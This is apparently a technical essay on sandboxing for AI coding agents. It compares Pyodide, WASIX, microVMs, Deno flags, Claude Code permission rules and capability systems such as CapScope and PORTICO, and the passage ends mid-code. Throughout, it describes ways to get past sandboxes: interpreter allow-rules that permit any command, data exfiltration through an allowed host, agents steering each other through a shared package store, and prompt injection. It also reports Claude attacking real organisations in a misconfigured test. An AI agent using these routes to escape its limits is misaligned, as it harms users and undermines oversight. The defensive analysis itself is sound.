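### Start-up time and memory

panel-live gives 5 to 15 seconds as the typical time for a first load in the browser, with another 1 to 10 seconds for each additional package. Later runs on the same page take less than a second. Each page uses roughly 300 to 500 megabytes of memory. These are a developer's estimates of what users should expect, and they include Panel, a fairly large library for building dashboards.

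Cloudflare's much lower figures for its isolates are for JavaScript. An agent that needs pandas also has to load a Python interpreter and its libraries. According to panel-live's figures, Python in a browser uses as much memory as Cloudflare reports for a container, and it takes longer to start. Part of the delay is downloading, and a company running Pyodide on its own servers could avoid much of it by keeping the files nearby or loading Python before a request arrives. In the browser, though, Pyodide unpacks and installs every package again each time it starts.

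Memory is also limited, to 2 gigabytes according to panel-live. This is another platform gap. Wasm programs could address at most 4 gigabytes before version 3.0 of the WebAssembly standard, released in September 2025. That version added 64-bit addresses, which allow much more, as Cloud Native Now's *WebAssembly 3.0 Delivers Major Performance and Language Support Upgrades* reports. Python packages can't use the extra memory yet, because the new PyEmscripten wheels are still built for 32-bit Wasm.

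### Porting a tool server

Agents often use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs called MCP servers to offer functions that a model can call. Suppose a company has a Python MCP server that runs the sales script on request, and wants to turn it into a WASI component, a Wasm program that declares which outside functions it needs. The table lists the main changes.

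| Part of the server | What the developer has to do | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| pandas, and Pydantic's compiled core | Compile them for WASI and link them into the component | Platform |
| Outgoing web requests | Replace the usual HTTP library with calls to WASI's HTTP client | Platform |
| Incoming web requests | Provide a function for the host to call, since the server can't listen on a port itself | Mostly platform |
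| Background threads | Rewrite the code without them | Platform |
| `git commit` | Get the host to supply a `repo.commit()` function | Both |
| `sales.csv` | Get the host to open one folder | Security |

Even a server with no compiled code of its own depends on compiled code if it uses the official Python toolkit for MCP, because the toolkit requires Pydantic, whose core is written in Rust. Pydantic has published a PyEmscripten wheel for the core, but that wheel works only in a JavaScript host, so a WASI component needs a separate build. In the *PEP 783* acceptance thread, the company described its work on the wheel and called the process "a bit convoluted". Willison records that an earlier attempt to compile Rust packages for Pyodide needed a preview version of the Rust compiler, a special setting for handling errors and an exactly matching version of Emscripten.

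Willison's other ports varied in difficulty. Once compiled, cysqlite passed 115 of its 116 tests and skipped the other. The Markdown library cmarkgfm needed new code to connect its C functions to Python, because its existing method didn't work in Pyodide. Willison's tool for using language models couldn't use OpenAI's standard Python library, which depends on an HTTP package that fails in browsers, so the port sends its requests through the browser instead.

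Compiled code can be harder to run outside a JavaScript host. A coding agent compiled MicroQuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C, and got it working in Node.js, Deno and Pyodide. Wasmtime, which runs Wasm without a browser or JavaScript engine, was harder because MicroQuickJS handles errors by jumping directly from one C function to another. The agent eventually made it work with what Willison calls "a gross hack". The difficulty came from C's control flow and was unrelated to what the engine was allowed to access.

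Since a full port takes so much work, developers often leave the server outside and put only the risky code in Wasm. Pydantic's MCP Run Python server ran in Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission settings, and used Pyodide to run Python code written by a model. Willison's example command limited the server's file access to one folder but let it use the whole network. Deno's settings applied to the whole process, so anything the model's code could reach through JavaScript had the same network access.

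A developer can also replace the missing features one at a time. PyMode's *Limitations* describes a version of Python for WASI that runs on Cloudflare's servers and has no sockets or threads. PyMode instead offers `pymode.http` for web requests and `pymode.parallel` for dividing up work. New code can use these easily, but an existing library that calls Python's standard `socket` module still fails, so its author or user has to rewrite part of it. This is much the same work as rewriting code for capabilities, although the immediate cause here is the platform.

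### Wasm runtimes that imitate UNIX

panel-live says that the lack of child processes is a fundamental limit of WebAssembly that nobody can work around. This is true of Pyodide at present but not of Wasm in general. In 2023 the company Wasmer introduced WASIX, which extends the first WASI release with much of what UNIX programs expect. A WASIX program can start other programs, copy itself with `fork()`, create threads and open sockets. The programs it starts must also be compiled for Wasm, but with a suitable build of Git, line D could stay as it is.

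WASIX gives Wasm programs a Unix-like interface, as KeyNIX did on KeyKOS, and the runtime's developers do most of the compatibility work instead of application developers. The host can still limit a program's access, for example by withholding the network or mapping only one folder into the sandbox.

It restores ambient authority inside the sandbox. Once the host turns on networking, any library in the program can try to connect to any address the host's rules allow. pandas could start Git just as the script can, and both could read every file in the mapped folders.

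Standard WASI makes a milder version of this compromise by allowing file lookup by name and, in its third release, implicit network access. WASIX goes further, mainly by adding support for processes, which matter a lot to coding agents because many development tools start other tools.

For an agent working on a software project, the user would probably have to map the whole project folder, turn on the network and supply a Git password. The sandboxed code would then have about as much authority as it would in a microVM set up the same way, but it could run only programs compiled for WASIX, whereas the microVM could run any ordinary Linux program.

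## Agent products that moved to microVMs or native processes

If Premise 4 is right, developers will choose microVMs over Wasm sandboxes because of this difference in compatibility. We can compare this prediction with the reasons given by the makers of five projects that had used Pyodide to run Python for agents and that replaced it or closed between December 2025 and July 2026.

### Five projects that gave up Pyodide

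n8n is a workflow-automation product in which users link services together and can add steps written in Python. LangChain and Hugging Face make software for building agents, and agents built with Hugging Face's smolagents library act by writing Python. Cohere, a language-model company, published a Python sandbox called Terrarium. The fifth project is MCP Run Python, Pydantic's tool server.

| Project | Date | What replaced Pyodide | Reason the maker gave |
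|---|---|---|---|
| n8n's Python steps | 8 December 2025 | Native Python in separate processes | Security and speed |
| langchain-sandbox | 14 January 2026 | Hosted sandboxes, or code execution by the model's provider | None |
| MCP Run Python | 30 January 2026 | Monty, an interpreter for part of Python | Security and speed |
| smolagents' Wasm option | May 2026 | The container and hosted options it already had | None |
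| Terrarium | Between March and July 2026 | Nothing | None |

Pydantic gave the fullest explanation, in a notice on its *MCP Run Python* page. The company said it had found no safe way to run Python in Pyodide with reasonable delays. It added that Deno, the JavaScript runtime it had put around Pyodide, had no good way to limit memory, so one program could use up all the memory on the machine. With Monty, which supports only a subset of Python, Pydantic accepted less compatibility in return for security and speed. Under Premise 4, one would expect the opposite choice.

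Speed is a plausible reason for the move, because Pyodide starts slowly. In an example from LangChain, creating and printing an array of three numbers took 2.9 seconds. *Agent Sandboxing*, a comparison of the available options, gives a microVM's startup time as 100 to 500 milliseconds.

The best evidence of compatibility trouble also comes from langchain-sandbox. LangChain warned users that they couldn't retrieve files the sandboxed code had written, and advised them to replace `requests`, the usual Python library for web requests, with another library. The sales script from earlier would have been of little use there, because nobody could have retrieved the updated table. LangChain had promoted the sandbox as a way to run untrusted Python without containers or a remote service. When it archived the project, it recommended remote services but didn't say whether these limitations were the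 reason.

Hugging Face said equally little about dropping Pyodide, the Wasm option in smolagents. It had added the option for people who didn't want to depend on Docker, and *New in smolagents v1.20.0* described it as a first version with known limitations. Roucher (2026) still advertised it in *smolagents 1.25.0* on 14 May, but the later edition of Hugging Face's *Python code executors* omits it without explanation. That edition also warns that the library's restricted local interpreter "is not a security sandbox", although the earlier edition had called it suitable for untrusted code. The developers were evidently reconsidering security at about the time they dropped Pyodide.

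Cohere may simply have neglected Terrarium. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded in April 2025 that Terrarium's code had last changed in June 2024, two months after Cohere created the project. Cohere later released a security fix and then archived it.

Security is still a likely motive in all three unexplained cases, because researchers had found the projects' restrictions on Python code incomplete. Tokarev and Pearl (2026) report these findings in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* and add that LangChain and Cohere archived their projects after receiving such reports. The timing is consistent with a security motive, but Tokarev and Pearl made some of the reports and have an interest in showing that those reports mattered.

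Pyodide isn't a capability system, so these decisions are weaker evidence about capabilities than they first appear. The products mostly relied on lists of forbidden Python features, whereas Joe-E uses an approved list. Grist, a spreadsheet product with a similar problem, kept Pyodide and moved it into Deno with restricted permissions, so leaving Pyodide wasn't the only possible response.

### What n8n's users lost in the upgrade

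n8n now runs Python steps in what it calls task runners, which are separate processes. For Python it requires "external mode", in which the runner has a container of its own. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* gives "better security and performance" as the reason. Native Python can also use compiled packages that have no Pyodide build, but n8n didn't list that among its reasons.

The added security came mainly from the separate container. In February 2026, two months after the change, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) reported that the new runner's restrictions on Python code were incomplete too. In external mode, code that got past them was still inside the runner's container. n8n chose a container, not a microVM, which was probably the practical choice for a product that many customers install on their own servers, where hardware support for virtual machines isn't guaranteed.

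Users had to find and edit every place in their code that was incompatible with the native version, though the edits were small. The native version dropped built-in variables such as `_input` and no longer accepted dot notation for accessing data, so users had to change `item.json.amount` to `item["json"]["amount"]`.

The upgrade also caused other problems. In the forum thread *Python Code gone after Update to v2.x*, a user opened a Python step after upgrading and found that n8n's sample code had replaced their own. They recovered the original from a backup. Another user complained about having to rewrite an automation that had worked for years. A third, on the hosting system Cloudron, kept their code in a later upgrade but had nothing to run it with, so they converted all of it to JavaScript. According to one reply, n8n fixed the disappearing code in version 2.5.

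In *Upgrade path when moving from Pyodide to Python Native*, HenrikOssipoff wrote that a few of their company's critical workflows used Pyodide and stopped working as soon as the company switched on the native runner. Pyodide and the native runner couldn't run side by side, so the company couldn't convert its workflows one at a time without an interruption. It could stay on n8n version 1 for a while, but n8n promised only three more months of fixes for it.

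These forum posts are too few to establish how common the problems were. The problems arose because the new runtime was incompatible with code users had already written for Pyodide, not because of capability restrictions. A fair test of premise 1 has to allow for ordinary incompatibilities like these.

n8n 2.0 also provides a small example of the other half of premise 4, in which people restore compatibility with a broad grant. The new runners don't let JavaScript code evaluate a string as code, and this broke a convenience function called `$evaluateExpression()`. n8n tells users to rewrite the step if they can. Otherwise they can set `N8N_RUNNERS_INSECURE_MODE=true`, which turns off the runner's security measures in order to bring back one function. n8n discourages this on production systems.

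### What a microVM adds to Deno's permission flags

Deno, the runtime that Pydantic, LangChain and Hugging Face had all put around Pyodide, gives a program no access to files or the network unless the person starting it allows this with flags. A JavaScript version of the sales script might start like this:

```
deno run --allow-read=sales.csv --allow-write=sales.csv \
         --allow-net=rates.example --allow-run=git report.js
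```

The flags allow much less access than a program normally gets, but they aren't capabilities because they apply to the whole process. Every library that `report.js` loads can read the sales table, contact the rates service and start Git just by naming them, so the script still has ambient authority, though over fewer things. In a capability version, `report.js` could pass the open table to a parsing library without also giving it the network connection.

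In Pydantic's MCP Run Python, the installer needed to write to the package folder, but the model's code was only supposed to read from it. Deno can't give two parts of one process different permissions, so Pydantic started it twice, first to install the packages and then to run the code with read-only access.

The last flag also grants more access than it appears to. Once Deno starts Git, the operating system runs Git with the user's own permissions and Deno's other flags don't apply to it, so Git can read any file the user can. A microVM confines Git along with everything else inside it, so Git can read only what someone has put there.

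The company behind Deno launched a service of this kind, Deno Sandbox, on 3 February 2026. Each sandbox is a Linux microVM, so it can run programs in any language, install packages and keep services running in the background. It also has limits that the flags can't set, which Deno lists as two processors, up to 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk, and a lifetime of at most 30 minutes.

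In its launch announcement, Deno explained that customers were building platforms where a model writes code that runs immediately, without review. Such code often calls a language model itself, so it needs network access and a secret key. Deno's stated concern was therefore security, although its documentation also advertises the "full Linux environment". For JavaScript, the company suggested that customers keep using the flags as a second barrier inside the microVM.

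Compatibility appears much more directly in the reasons for ending Deno itself. On 9 October 2026, Deno announced that its team was joining Cloudflare. Deno would support the runtime for one more year and close Deno Deploy, the hosting service on which Deno Sandbox runs, after six months. Willison (2026), in *Deno is joining Cloudflare*, quotes Ryan Dahl, who created both Deno and Node.js, the older JavaScript runtime that Deno was meant to improve on. Dahl wrote that Deno had been "sucked into the gravity well of node compatibility" and had to behave exactly as Node does. He added that some security benefit was not enough to justify rebuilding something that already worked.

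This is the clearest statement from any of these makers that old software held back a more restrictive runtime. Deno could run Node programs, but supporting them took over the project and left users with less reason to switch. Meanwhile, Node had added its own permission flags, though without lists of permitted hosts. However, Dahl was explaining why the runtime ended, not why anyone would choose a microVM. Deno is helping its paying customers move to Cloudflare Workers, which runs code in isolates, so some may leave microVMs.

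### What agents run on in late 2026

Several companies now sell hosted sandboxes for agents. According to Modal's *Best code execution sandbox for OpenAI Agents SDK*, OpenAI added support for seven of them to its toolkit for building agents in April 2026: Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. LangChain has dropped its own sandbox, and its *Sandboxes* describes connections to Modal, Daytona and Deno.

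The table shows what some of these services use. It also covers products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its sources are Willison's *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, Hugging Face and *Platforms*, a guide to agent tools.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai | A container under gVisor |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | An ordinary process, restricted by Seatbelt on macOS or Bubblewrap on Linux |
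| Claude Code on the web | A Firecracker microVM |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A full virtual machine on the user's computer |
| E2B | Firecracker microVMs |
| Blaxel | Virtual machines that wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds |
| Deno Sandbox | Linux microVMs |

Premise 4 is too narrow because it mentions only microVMs, and Anthropic alone uses four kinds of boundary. But all the products in the table run ordinary programs, and none requires the agent's code to handle capabilities. Cloudflare's isolates are the main exception among the large providers.

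Anthropic's choices seem to depend on where the agent works. Claude Code on a developer's computer has to use the projects and tools already there, and a restricted process can do so without copying them into a virtual machine. A hosted agent starts without an existing environment, so the provider can give it a complete machine.

MicroVMs also have a compatibility problem, because they need hardware support that many hosted machines don't expose to users. Willison asked an agent in the web version of Claude Code to test a microVM product called smol machines. The agent found that it was already running inside a Firecracker microVM and couldn't start another one there. It finished the tests on GitHub's build servers, which provide that support.

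A list of supported products doesn't show how much people use each one, and the available download and star counts don't help much. Tokarev and Pearl report that PyPI recorded about 586,000 downloads of smolagents in a month in mid-2026, but automated systems made an unknown share of those, and developers had to choose the Wasm sandbox to use it. Terrarium was small, with 242 stars on GitHub in April 2025. The projects that left Pyodide may have had few users who ran agent code in it, so their departure may have moved little work to microVMs.

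### Control at the edge of the microVM

The person who creates a microVM can decide what goes in and what the programs there can reach outside. Suppose that the exchange-rate service in the sales script requires a secret key. With Deno Sandbox's Python library, a developer could write:

```python
with sdk.sandbox.create(
    allow_net=["rates.example"],
    secrets={"RATES_KEY": {"hosts": ["rates.example"], "value": key}},
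) as sandbox:
    ...   # copy in the files and run the script
```

The script's `RATES_KEY` setting contains a placeholder instead of the real key, and the script sends it to the rates service as it would the real key. All the script's traffic passes through a proxy outside the microVM, which replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to `rates.example` and blocks requests to any other host. Malicious code could copy the placeholder, but it would be useless elsewhere.

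This partly solves the problem with passwords in microVMs. pandas can no longer read the key and send it to somebody else, but it can still use the key because the proxy can't distinguish one library's requests from another's. With a capability, the script could also have withheld that access from pandas.

Deno also lets a developer attach a storage volume to a particular sandbox, read-only if necessary, much as a WASI host opens folders before a program starts. n8n does something comparable without a microVM. Since version 2.0, its file-handling steps can use only the `~/.n8n-files` folder by default.

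In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers with a common interface, so developers can get this kind of control without relying on one company's product. The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends in only the code to be run. The servers can limit that code's network access to listed hosts and substitute secrets as Deno does. They work with existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

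A list of allowed hosts is a filter with the same weakness as those in the earlier pull-request example. Allowing a server allows everything the server offers. Anthropic overlooked this in one of its own sandboxes, which allowed access to `api.anthropic.com`. Code in the sandbox could send data out by uploading files to that address.

The edge also depends on someone setting it correctly, and Deno Sandbox allows all outgoing traffic unless the developer supplies a list. Anthropic found a serious configuration mistake when it reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking abilities. It had told Claude that the test environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the access on. In six of the runs, Claude treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise and broke into them or otherwise caused real harm. A developer could make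 a similar mistake with capabilities by passing in an unrestricted network object, but a capability system starts with no network access, so someone would have to add it.

Sandboxes can also affect each other through a shared resource. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages, although no sandbox's boundary was broken. A capability system that let the agents write to the same store would have allowed this too, so the remedy is to give them read-only access or separate stores.

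### A division of labour

Developers chose ordinary Linux or native Python over Pyodide mostly for security and speed, so these decisions give premise 4 only limited support. Compatibility probably influenced which replacement they chose, because a hosted service that can run any Linux program suits far more customers than one that needs a special build of every package.

The Pyodide products never offered capabilities to the code they ran, so the move away from Pyodide was not a failure of capabilities. The microVM runs old software, and a small amount of trusted code at its edge controls what that software can reach. KeyKOS used the same division when it ran UNIX in a guest environment. Neither design protects something valuable, such as a customer database, from an untrusted package in the same sandbox.

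The user can narrow access further by splitting a job between microVMs. One could hold the sales table and fetch the rates, and another could hold the Git repository and have no network access. pandas then couldn't read or change the repository. The extra microVM adds less than a second of startup time, but someone has to separate the steps and decide what passes between them. Those tasks were also most of the work when Capsicum's developers converted gzip.

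## Broad permissions granted to coding agents

Under Premise 4, developers respond to compatibility costs either by choosing microVMs or by granting broad permissions. The best figures on broad permissions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file. A user who gets tired of a question can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt.

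### Why a rule for Python allows any command

Suppose the office worker with the sales script wants Claude Code to run Python scripts without asking. They add the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any shell command that starts with `python`. They have no rule for deleting folders or pushing changes to the company's git server, so they expect Claude Code to ask before doing either. But both of these commands match the Python rule:

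```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana/reports')"
python -c "import subprocess; subprocess.run(['git', 'push', '--force'])"
```

The first deletes a folder, and the second can overwrite the server's copy of the project's history. Python can delete any file the user can delete and start any program the user can start, so permission to run any Python code amounts to permission to run any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists permission rules of this kind, for Python, Node, Ruby and similar languages, among those "known to grant arbitrary code execution".

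A narrower rule may not help much. `Bash(python report.py)` allows only one script, but an agent that can also edit `report.py` can put any command in it. Similarly, *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that allowing an agent to use the Python test runner `pytest` also allows it to run whatever code the project's own modules contain, because `pytest` loads them.

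Rules that forbid specific commands are easy to get around. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked only a command's text. To stop an agent from deleting files, a user would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands.

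### What Claude Code's users allow

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures for June 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a shell allow-rule | 49.5% |
| With a rule that allowed every shell command | 5% |
| With a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as wide | 43% |
| Users who had ever turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
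| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks off | 25% |

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had a very broad rule. Broad rules are common either way. The share of users with an allow-rule was also growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

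The figures show what users permitted, and agents may never have misused most of those permissions. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions without checks ran inside a container or a virtual machine. A developer who turns off the prompts in a disposable microVM takes much less risk than one who does so on a laptop full of company files.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether the prompts protect people who leave them on. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no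 harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little to lose whether the command came early or late, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the study to argue for a feature that replaces most of the prompts, but its usage data supports the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do consider some requests, especially those about what the agent is going to do overall.

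In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most of its plans. With this setting, a model reviews the agent's actions.

### Tired users or blocked tools?

Broad permissions are evidence for premise 4 mainly where a narrower permission had blocked a tool. Most of Anthropic's figures probably reflect users getting tired of prompts instead. The sales script runs under Claude Code's prompts as long as the user keeps approving them, but the agent writes a slightly different command each time, so a rule allowing one exact command rarely matches the next. The broader rule `Bash(python:*)` stops the prompts, and compatibility with old software isn't involved.

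Claude Code's optional sandbox is a better test, because it can make tools fail. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. To run the sales script there, the user would have to allow connections to the rates service and give Git access to its settings in their home folder. Next week's script might need a different service and another program's settings.

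In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Many coding agents respond to such failures by offering to run the command again outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off. This is the sequence premise 4 describes, in which a restriction breaks an ordinary tool and the user responds by granting broad permissions. Zhong and colleagues count a poorly fitting sandbox among the causes in 41 of their 290 reports. Those 41 include sandboxes that allowed too much as well as those that blocked too much, and people usually file a report only when something has gone wrong, so we can't use the count to estimate how often this sequence occurs.

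### Excess permissions in Android and Deno

The main objection to using this evidence is that Claude Code's prompts and allow-rules aren't capabilities. They control which command the agent may start, and the command then runs with the user's ambient authority. In a capability runtime where Python code could reach only `sales.csv`, permission to run any Python code would be fairly harmless. Anthropic's figures may therefore be evidence only that people find fine-grained permissions tedious, whatever kind of system enforces them.

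Experience with Android supports this objection. As *Ajar* (2026) recounts, Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway in 2011 that compared the permissions an Android app requested with those its code needed, and they found that a large fraction of apps requested too many. Poor documentation was a major reason, since a developer who isn't sure which permission a function needs can avoid an error by requesting several. The developers had written these apps for Android, so they weren't requesting extra permissions to keep old programs running.

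Deno's permission flags gave developers a similar choice. A bare `--allow-net`, with no host named, permits every connection, which Deno describes as broader than most programs need. Of 5,400 packages from Deno's public registry in November 2022, 1,123 had documentation of the permissions they required. Only 53 of those listed specific files, hosts or programs, and 33 had instructions to turn on every permission. Package authors wrote these instructions and often can't know which files or hosts a user will need, so users may have granted less. But a precise command can need a separate entry for each file or host, and a user has to work out what every dependency does. On Windows, one package for opening web pages needed only permission to start programs. On Linux it also needed permission to read files, because a dependency checked which Linux distribution it was running on. The package's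 documentation didn't mention the extra permission.

Android and Deno support a more general claim than premise 4, namely that people grant overly broad permissions when specifying narrower ones takes repeated effort or knowledge they don't have, even if the software is new. Capability systems can have this problem too, since a developer in a hurry can pass an agent an object that controls a whole database when the agent needs only one table.

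### The powerbox

Capability designers reply that the user shouldn't have to make a separate decision about permission at all. On a personal computer, they would use a powerbox, which is a trusted file chooser. Suppose a spreadsheet program starts without access to any of the user's files:

1. The user clicks Open, and the program asks the powerbox for a file.
2. The powerbox, which can see all the user's files, lists them in a window that the program can't read.
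3. The user chooses `sales.csv`.
4. The powerbox gives the program a capability for that file and no others.

The user has to choose a file anyway, so granting access to it takes no extra step. They don't have to write a list of rules or respond to a prompt that they might approve without reading. Web browsers handle uploads in much the same way, since a page can read only the file the user picks. macOS does this for sandboxed apps through a component Apple calls Powerbox. This approach also reduces compatibility problems, because a program that already uses the system's standard Open window may need little or no change.

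A coding agent, however, chooses its own files. A request such as "fix the failing tests" doesn't specify any, and the agent may then carry out hundreds of file operations. If the powerbox opened a window for each one, the user would be back to answering prompts, many about unfamiliar files. If the agent made the choice itself, a malicious instruction hidden in a project file could lead it to choose the user's passwords, and the powerbox would grant access to them.

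The user could instead choose a whole folder, as they already do when they start an agent in a project directory. This would help with some of the worst accidents. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which they could determine the extent of the harm. But restricting an agent to the project folder doesn't protect the files inside it, and ordinary tools also need access outside it. For example, programs read the user's settings, and package managers write to shared folders.

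YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, is closer to a powerbox. It prompts the user when a program tries to use a sensitive file, and the user can turn the answer into a rule. It checks access to the file itself, so the check applies whether the agent uses `rm` or Python. It also holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so most changes don't need approval beforehand. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS, the same as without it, and needed less input from the user. Of 11 other tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and YoloFS held back the changes in the other 3 so that the user could still reject them.

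The agent still chooses the file that the user is asked about, so the wording of the question matters. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) recommends building the explanation shown to the user from facts that the permission system holds, such as the task and the access requested. If the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who has misled the agent can mislead the user as well.

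### Giving an agent authority for one task

Several researchers have instead tried to limit the agent to what its current task needs. Some services already support such limits. GitHub, for instance, can issue an access token that expires after an hour and is restricted to specified repositories and permissions. Deciding what the task needs, ideally without asking the user, is harder.

CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, decides what an agent may use before the agent reads any project files. In a separate call, it gives a language model only the user's request and the file names, and the model predicts which files and commands the task will require. CapScope then fixes this list, and no agent working on the task can use anything outside it. If the main agent delegates work, each helper gets only part of the list. For example, the helper that runs the tests can't edit the source code,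 so a malicious instruction in the test output can't make it do so.

CapScope was tested on five small Python repairs, with malicious instructions planted in every run. The unwanted action occurred in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 47 of 75 when the agents had ambient authority. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 72 without it. Only two of CapScope's seven failures occurred because the prediction omitted a permission the repair needed. In two others, the helper that ran the tests suggested the right edit, but the suggestion never reached the helper that was allowed to make it. In the remaining three, the repair passed its tests but the run timed out.

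The average run took 316 seconds, up from 145. Part of the delay came from agents retrying actions that CapScope had refused, so the slowdown might be smaller in ordinary work without an attack.

With CapScope, the agent still refers to files by name, and CapScope looks up whether that agent may use them, so it isn't a full capability system. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which gives the agent something closer to a real capability. Suppose the agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and then to `serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks a list written for the task and issues temporary handles for reading and editing that file. Once the tests pass, those handles stop working, and the agent can't use the file again without a new grant.

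| System and test | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope, small repairs | 68 of 75 | 72 of 75 with ambient authority |
| PORTICO, small coding tasks | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185 with one fixed list of permissions |
| PORTICO, real projects | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 when handles never expired |
| YoloFS, routine tasks | 99% of 112 | 99% without YoloFS |

On the small coding tasks, the agent completed just 21% when Santos-Grueiro gave it only the starting permissions, so it needs some way to request more. On the real projects, taking access away caused problems. Some grants ended too early, some tasks had no way to renew access, and sometimes the model didn't request it again. These problems aren't inevitable, since the agent completed all 14 tasks in a separate run on real projects with PORTICO.

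Someone also has to write the list for each task, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. If it takes longer than answering a few prompts, users are likely to write a broad list and reuse it, much as they do with `Bash(python:*)`.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, though most of the commercial agents it examined did.

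### Can models choose their own limits?

A model could write the list of permissions, as in CapScope, but current models aren't very good at it. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* on 120 terminal tasks with human-checked permissions. The models often left out files that a task needed and included sensitive files that it didn't. Giving them more time to reason didn't fix this. They did better when they first worked through the task to find everything it might need and then reviewed each item. This two-step method raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

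Training can also make a model use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalised it for using more authority than a task required. The model completed the task safely in 98.48% of attempts, up from 64.36%, and its excess use of authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These results are for the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% in a smaller test. All the test tasks used the same kind of environment as the training tasks. Tu and Tu don't suggest that training can replace permission checks or a sandbox.

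### What ordinary restrictions cost agents

Much of the success that agents lose under restrictions may have nothing to do with capability systems. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks under the kinds of rules that companies already use. The strictest setting allowed connections only to listed hosts, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Losing administrator rights, which Unix has withheld from ordinary users for decades, alone accounted for about 15 of the 18 points lost by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

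A company that sees its agents fail this often has a practical reason to loosen the rules, as premise 4 predicts. But the original tasks came with administrator rights and few restrictions, so they favor methods that depend on both. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks under the strictest rules. Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions for another 32, and only the remaining 7 were impossible, because they required something the rules prohibited. Nobody told the agents the rules, so they discovered each one when a command failed. An agent that knew the rules from the start might have found more of the new solutions.

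## Whether code written by models avoids the cost

Earlier capability systems had to run programs people already had, but an agent can write new code that uses only what its sandbox provides. If it can do a whole job that way, there is no existing code to port or tame, and premise 3, that agent runtimes impose the old compatibility costs, is false for that job.

### How Code Mode works

An agent usually calls a tool by writing a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The result goes back to the model, which copies what it needs into the next message. Varda and Pai (2025), in *Code Mode*, argue that models are better at writing programs than at writing these messages, because they have seen far more real code in training. Cloudflare's Code Mode therefore asks the model for a program that calls the tools. For the sales task from earlier, it would work like this:

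1. The host describes the objects it is willing to share in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with declared types. If the tools come from an MCP server, Cloudflare's software generates this description automatically.
2. The model reads the description and writes a program.
3. The host loads the program into a new isolate with those objects and switches off the network. Cloudflare calls this service Dynamic Workers.
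4. When the program calls a method, the method runs outside the isolate, where the host keeps any passwords.
5. The model sees only what the program finally returns or prints.

```typescript
// 1. What the model is shown
interface Sales { read(): Promise<Row[]>; write(rows: Row[]): Promise<void>; }
interface Rates { latest(): Promise<Record<string, number>>; }
interface Repo  { commit(message: string): Promise<void>; }
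```

```javascript
// 2. What the model writes
export default {
  async addDollars(param, env) {
    const rows = await env.SALES.read();
    const rates = await env.RATES.latest();
    for (const row of rows) row.usd = row.amount * rates[row.currency];
    await env.SALES.write(rows);
    await env.REPO.commit("Add dollars");
  }
}

// 3. How the host loads it
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
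  mainModule: "agent.js",
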